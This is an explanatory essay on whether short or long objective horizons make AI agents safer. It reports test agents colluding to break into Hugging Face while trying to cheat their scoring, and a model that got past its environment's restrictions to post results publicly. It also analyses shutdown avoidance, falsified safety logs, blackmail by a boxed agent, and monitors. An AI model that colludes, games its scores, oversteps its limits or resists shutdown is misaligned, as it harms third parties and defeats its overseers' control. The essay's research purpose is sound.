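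Kagan also denies that a long series of imperceptible changes can add up to a perceptible one. He argues that if a victim says "no" when asked about pain with no current and "yes" with the full current, some single press must change the answer, and that press makes a difference to how the victim feels. Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that some boundaries are vague, so there may be no precise point at which one more act makes things worse. This dispute matters more for harms such as a gradual loss of trust than for harms to servers and rivers, where instruments can measure small changes.

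Giving each agent an equal share of the blame doesn't solve the problem either. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each person's share is five lives, but any one of them could have left to save somebody else. As Kagan points out, a share of the total doesn't show what difference one act makes. Dividing an allowance between factories can still be useful, because it keeps the total within the limit.

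### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies the idea of accumulation to society as a whole. The *decisive* hypothesis is that AI causes human extinction or permanent collapse through a sudden, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

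The server example shows how this might happen. If agents already use 95 per cent of the server's capacity, an ordinary 10 per cent rise in demand will overload it, although the same rise would have been harmless when the server was half empty. Investigators who looked only at the final rise would miss most of the cause.

Kasirzadeh supports the hypothesis by analysing how social systems depend on one another, and leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other research. The disruptions include manipulation, misinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks, and can come from many unrelated AI systems. Giving one system a longer-term objective would therefore do little about the others, and each system could pass its own tests while the total harm kept growing.

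### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in bounded runs, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

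At most a few per cent of the agents were involved, but they didn't act independently. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. One agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did, so multiplying a low risk per run by the number of runs would have given a poor estimate of the danger.

The harm to Hugging Face didn't count in any run's score. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the tests were scored so they could cheat, but OpenAI reports that they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

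The incident shows that scoring each run can leave out serious harm, but it is weak evidence about short horizons. The break-in happened while runs were still in progress, so the harm came early enough to be counted. Longer runs with the same scoring would still have left it out. Better foresight might not have helped either, because agents that joined the attack recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Others refused to take part for that reason.

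Limiting an agent to a bounded run doesn't guarantee that it will act as if it cares only about that run. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, and METR found a general inclination to help other agents. However, some of the agents that took this risk had little of their budget left or believed they could no longer pass, so they may have had little to lose.

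METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI points to several possible causes, including training that had reinforced cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and habits learned from working in teams. Neither investigation compared these agents with similar ones trained on a longer objective, so the incident can't show whether short episodes contributed.

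These runs contained clear signs of trouble, unlike a single harmless request to a server. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but no such monitoring covered these tests. The company is also making more use of graders that judge how an agent does a task as well as whether it succeeds. Such a grader could penalise a break-in during the run in which it happens, but it couldn't detect an overloaded server from one agent's requests unless somebody also gave it the total number of requests.

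## Would a longer horizon be safer?

If an agent neglects harm that arrives after its objective ends, engineers could make the objective longer. This helps only if the reward counts the harm. Suppose the pump agent's reward counts the motor that a greased bearing wrecks but not the pipe that the solvent corrodes:

| Later harm | Objective ends at midnight | Objective covers the year |
|---|---|---|
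| The reward counts it (wrecked motor) | Greases the bearing | Fits the new bearing |
| The reward omits it (corroded pipe) | Uses the solvent | Uses the solvent |

A longer horizon may put the pipe in more danger. If managers plan to ban the solvent next week, an agent with a year-long objective has a reason to hide the corrosion, because the ban would take away months of faster cleaning, while an agent whose objective ends at midnight would lose nothing from it. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the long-term recommender also shifted users' tastes further than the myopic one did.

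When the reward does count the harm, an agent with a long objective can do things that one with a short objective can't. Barak and Edelman note that a system trained to maximise long-term reward can make moves that look wrong at first, such as sacrificing a queen in chess. An agent with a long objective can also learn from delayed damage that no supervisor predicted.

### Having something to lose

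An agent with a longer objective has its own reason to follow rules, because being caught could cost it later reward. Suppose the pump agent earns 8 points a day and could gain 5 more today by falsifying a safety log. There is a 10 per cent chance that managers will find out overnight and shut the agent down for good. Its later days are worth 8γ/(1 − γ) to it today:

| Daily γ | Value of all later days | Cost of a 10% risk of permanent shutdown |
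|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at midnight | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 0.82 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 72 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 792 | 79 |

The agent leaves the log alone if the risk costs it more than 5 points, which happens when γ is above about 0.86.

But the last column also shows how much reward the agent would give up to remove a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, whatever the managers' reason for shutting it down. With γ = 0.99, it would give up nearly ten days' reward to stop them from replacing it with a better system, and just as much to make a falsified log impossible to detect. The prospect of losing future reward can therefore lead an agent either to obey its overseers or to escape their control, depending on which means giving up less reward.

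This kind of restraint lasts only as long as the threat of a penalty. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that highly capable systems with misaligned goals would behave well while they expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, as is usual in training, and would seek power more directly once they detected that training was over. The threat also weakens as a known end approaches, as it does for the players who cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

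### Power and the discount factor

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied which goals give an agent a reason to seek power. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To calculate the power of a state, they average over many possible reward functions:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best possible return from the state − reward for the state itself)

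The formula subtracts the state's own reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the factor in front stops the total from growing with the horizon. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the better of two random rewards, so its power is 2/3.

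A small example shows how the horizon affects the choice between shutdown and staying on. An agent can accept shutdown or enter a corridor that leads to n rooms, and it can stay in any room for ever. With γ = 0, it compares only the rewards for shutdown and the corridor, so each is better half the time. When γ is close to 1, it compares shutdown with the best of the rooms, which is better n times out of n + 1. In general, avoiding shutdown is best for this share of reward functions:

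(1 − γ)/2 + γn/(n + 1)

| γ | With 3 rooms | With 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| Close to 1 | 75% | 99% |

Turner and colleagues' general theorems have different conditions for different horizons. They prove that agents tend to keep their options open for any γ, but only for environments with a strict symmetry, in which the futures available after one action contain a copy of the futures available after the other.

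Their result about shutdown needs less symmetry but applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. For any set of rewards, at least half of the ways of reassigning them among the states make it optimal to end up somewhere other than the shutdown state, provided the agent has somewhere else it could stay. In the game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are nothing like the game's usual score.

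Keeping options open can be harmless or even useful. Turner and colleagues suggest it would usually discourage a robot from breaking a vase. But they also conjecture, without proof, that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that agents with a low γ might accumulate short-term power instead. For example, a pump agent whose objective ends at midnight could still gain by locking its supervisor out for the afternoon.

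These theorems describe optimal behaviour in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. They also count every reassignment of rewards equally, although designers choose rewards with care. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, do not require optimality. Their result holds if the agent's decisions are retargetable, meaning that changing which outcomes it favours can redirect its choices. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that such results may still be of little use for predicting how real agents will behave, but are likely to be more predictive when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

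### Goals that training leaves open

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit an agent's training. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. An agent may learn to seek either the coin or the end of the level, because both goals earn the same reward. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

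Suppose a trained agent reaches an unfamiliar situation in which one action shuts it down. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another unfamiliar state that the agent could visit repeatedly produces a new goal. The new goal fits the training just as well, because neither reward was tested in training. But the agent can now collect the higher reward many times by staying on, whereas shutdown gives a reward only once. If n states allow such a swap, every goal that makes shutdown the best choice has n counterparts that make avoiding it the best choice, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

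The horizon determines how many states count towards n. The discounted number of visits to a state has to exceed 1. For a state that the agent reaches after d steps and can then stay in, this means

γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ) > 1

A state ten steps away qualifies if γ is above about 0.82, and a state 100 steps away if γ is above about 0.97. Lengthening the horizon brings more distant states into the calculation.

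Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from all those that fit the training rewards, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The assumption of a random pick is especially doubtful. If training included many shutdown requests, an agent might learn a general habit of complying, and the fraction n/(n + 1) would then overstate the danger. They also assume that rewards are never negative, but an agent that gets a negative reward for every step may prefer to be shut down.

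### A short objective in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent designed to have no reason to seek power in the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who also gives it rewards. It maximises reward only for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. By the time the agent's words can affect anything outside, all its rewards for the episode are fixed, so taking over the world would not increase them.

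The agent also has to believe this. It might suppose that its real reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, and try to trick the operator into having that number changed after he leaves. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's past experience can't show that this theory is wrong.

Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. They assume that a model that tracks the outside world as well as the room needs more memory than one that tracks only the room. As evidence, they found that among successful agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. Given this assumption, they prove that the probability that the agent settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty for memory use increases. They also prove that the agent eventually earns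 at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some early episodes.

The proof does not establish how the agent behaves before it settles on such models. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still offers only informal arguments about this period. The design also requires far too much computation to build.

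BoMAI's safety depends on its sealed room as well as its short objective. A pump agent can affect the outside world all day, so ending its objective at midnight doesn't provide the same protection.

BoMAI's objective also excludes what happens after the door opens. It is rewarded for convincing the operator, so a hidden flaw in a proposed medicine would not lower its reward. Cohen and colleagues think people could deal with such flaws by trial and error. After discovering one, the operators could return better informed and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. This would work better for a faulty proof than for a medicine that had already harmed patients.

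They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it got a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. But they argue that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving the room.

### Restricting long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal limit on long-term planning. It argues that an advanced agent has a strong incentive to take control away from people who might withhold its reward, and that long-term planning agents that don't use reinforcement learning have the same incentive. The proposal would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

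They favour a ban partly because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre where Cohen works, explains that testers might have to give an agent a real opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would. It adds that an agent has a reason to pass the test if it expects to lose future reward when caught.

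Regulators would need to recognise long-term planners. They could inspect the training reward, but short-term training can produce an agent with long-term goals. *Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. These sequences are easier to observe than goals, but they measure how long an agent works without supervision, not how far ahead its objective reaches.

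### Long tasks and long objectives

The length of an agent's task doesn't determine how far ahead the agent cares about consequences. An agent can work for a week without caring about the week after, or make a single decision with the next century in mind. Two recent reports of problems in long runs concern the length of the task.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, it spent an hour getting past the restrictions on its environment and then posted its results on a public website. It had been told to post them only on an internal channel, though the benchmark's instructions called for a public post.

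OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews each run as a whole, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something that no user would approve. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember helped. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

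The unwanted actions happened during the runs, so a grader could have penalised them before the runs ended. OpenAI doesn't report the time horizon of the model's training reward. The case shows that longer runs give an agent more opportunities to do harm, but not that a longer-horizon objective made it more likely to try.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested whether two language models could balance simple goals for 100 steps. In one task, the model had to keep two randomly fluctuating quantities close to a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini did this for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity until it was more than 200 above the target. In another run, the excess reached almost 11,000. With only one such quantity, both models mostly succeeded.

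In another task, the models divided up to ten units at each step between two goals and were rewarded for keeping the totals equal. One run of Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units almost equally at first but gave everything to one goal from the eleventh step on. The models saw separate rewards and penalties for each goal after every step, so neither a short objective nor a lack of foresight explains these failures. One of the researchers' hypotheses is that models copy their own recent actions.

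The study covers two small, older models, with ten runs per model on each task, and reports no overall failure rates. Some runs succeeded throughout. Like OpenAI's account, the study is a reason to test agents in runs as long as those they will have in actual use.

### Which mistakes can people still correct?

The best argument for short objectives is that they leave people free to correct the agent. If the pump agent greases a bearing, managers can discover the problem and change the reward, and the agent has nothing to gain tomorrow by stopping them. A long-term agent with a flawed reward may resist correction, so a short objective is safer when designers are unsure of the reward and can repair the damage.

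The best argument for long-term objectives is that some damage can't be repaired. If an agent poisons a river, correcting the agent next month won't bring back the fish. A longer horizon is likely to help if the reward reliably counts such harm and the agent has little opportunity to interfere with its overseers.

A moderate horizon can sometimes capture a large delayed loss without making survival very valuable to the agent. With γ = 0.82, the pump agent fits the new bearing but would give up only 3.6 points to remove a 10 per cent risk of shutdown. If a cut-off replaced discounting, it would have to fall after day 30 to include the lost motor. The agent would have 30 later days worth 8 points each, and would give up 24 points to remove the same risk. Discounting works better here because the single loss of 1,000 still matters after heavy discounting, while the small daily rewards soon become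 negligible.

However, the agent with γ = 0.82 would also falsify the safety log, because it would lose less from being caught than the 5 points it would gain. If it could prevent the shutdown by giving up 1 point, it would do that too. With that option, no value of γ would make it both fit the new bearing and accept the risk of shutdown.

Designers can instead keep the objective short-term and supply the foresight separately, as with a charge at midnight or MONA, which avoids giving the agent a stake in its own survival.

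Competition may push developers towards longer objectives anyway. In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, one critic suggested that almost everyone might adopt long-term systems even if the advantage were only equivalent to having 50 per cent more computing power. One reply was that training becomes more expensive and less rewarding as the horizon grows, so the most economical horizon could stay short for a long time. The critic also suggested that researchers could make short objectives more competitive by choosing a task with a long horizon and trying to solve it using only systems trained over a shorter one.
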